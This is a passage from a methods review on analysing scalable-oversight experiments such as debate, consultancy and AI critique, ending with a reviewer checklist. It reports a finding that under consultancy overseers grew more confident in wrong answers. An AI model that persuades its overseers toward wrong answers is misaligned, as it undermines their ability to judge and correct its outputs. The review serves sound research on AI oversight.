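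Jain and colleagues included a debate condition in which people saw two outputs from the fact-checking model, one for each verdict. Accuracy was 64.9 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent without help (p = 0.37). This was a weak test of debate, because they had not trained the model to argue for both sides and people had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition.

Elasky and colleagues' May 2026 study used debate to produce reward labels, which mark answers as correct or incorrect for use in training. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the overseer at classifying answers. Because the answers in that study are either right or wrong, a cumulative-link model would add nothing, but the analysis should still let the effect of debate vary by problem.

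Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI overseers. These came from only eight models and 100 subtopics, so they are weak evidence of how other models would respond. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent (p = 0.044), whereas Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (p = 0.068). Each model saw every debate twice, with the arguments in a different order. For single overseers, the researchers used tests that treat all judgements as independent, because judgements on the same topic had a correlation of 0.04 or less. This choice is reasonable if judgements on the two versions of the same debate are also weakly correlated. GPT-5.2's p-value is so close to 0.05 that even a modest correlation could make the result non-significant.

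### Data that could support a graded analysis

None of the analyses above fits an ordinal mixed model to graded judgements, although all four human experiments collected data that would allow something close to one. Jain and colleagues asked people how confident they were, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely", but did not use the answers. Combined with the verdict, they form an eight-step scale from "completely confident that the sentence is inaccurate" to "completely confident that it is accurate". The five verdicts on the original form would be less suitable, because "unsupported" and "disputed" have no obvious order. A comparison of the evidence version with the baseline could use this formula:

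```r
clmm(grade ~ protocol * label + (label | person) +
       (protocol | sentence), data = ratings)
```

`label` is the correct verdict, which came from three trained fact-checkers. With `label` coded as −½ and +½, the interaction measures discrimination and the fixed effect of `protocol` measures severity, as in the invented experiment. The percentage of correct answers can mix these two effects. If 80 per cent of the sentences were accurate, people could score higher just by saying "accurate" more often.

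Rahman and colleagues' data are the best suited to an ordinal mixed model, because 51 people worked under both protocols and each claim has an average of about seven sessions. Their score combines correctness with confidence, rising when someone becomes more confident in the right answer or less confident in the wrong one. Debate raised the score by about 15 points for both belief groups. Consultancy raised it by 7 points for sceptics and lowered it by 13 for people with mainstream beliefs. An ordinal model would avoid treating the steps between confidence scores as equal, but it would not correct for the order of the sessions.

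Carro and colleagues tested confidence separately from accuracy. Under consultancy, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly, so many people became surer of wrong answers. A single scale from confidently wrong to confidently right would show this directly. A model fitted to that scale could include random effects for topics and subtopics, but not for overseers, because each person completed only one session.

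Recchia and colleagues limited each probability to between 1 and 99 per cent, then converted it to log-odds. On this scale, moving from 98 to 99 per cent counts about 18 times as much as moving from 50 to 51, so a few very confident people can have a large influence. An ordinal model would use only the order of the probabilities. It might not converge either, since each question has only about four answers, so a Bayesian version would probably be necessary.

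Confidence is different from a quality grade, since someone can be completely confident that an answer deserves a 3. The early work on critique assistance comes closer to graded oversight, because people rated the outputs themselves. Saunders and colleagues' comparison of average grades would need expert reference grades to separate severity from discrimination.

McAleese and colleagues used their ratings only to see which critique scored higher, so a 6 against a 2 counts the same as a 6 against a 5. An ordinal model with a random intercept for each set of critiques that a person rated together would preserve the difference between these cases. Jain and colleagues describe the study's results as mixed because the AI critic outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the critic alone.

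Researchers have fitted ordinal mixed models to ratings of captions, counselling sessions and moral dilemmas, so anyone who collects quality grades under two oversight protocols can use these models.

### A checklist for readers and reviewers

Readers should look for the answers in the appendix, the analysis plan and the published code before concluding that the researchers overlooked something.

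1. What did overseers record, and did the researchers merge or discard any grades?
2. How many different people, outputs and topics are there? Repeated runs of one AI model count as one overseer.
3. Does the p-value compare two protocols, or one protocol before and after?
4. Did comparable people use both protocols in a balanced order, with equal practice?
5. Who chose the consultant's answer, and how often was it right?
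6. Does the model let the protocol's effect vary between overseers and between outputs? If not, how much variation would change the conclusion?
7. How many comparisons did the researchers make, and which one did they choose in advance?
8. If they say that a protocol helps one group more than another, did they test that difference?
9. If they found no significant effect, how large a benefit does the interval still allow?
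10. If overseers gave grades, does the analysis separate severity from discrimination, and does the paper show how often each grade occurred?
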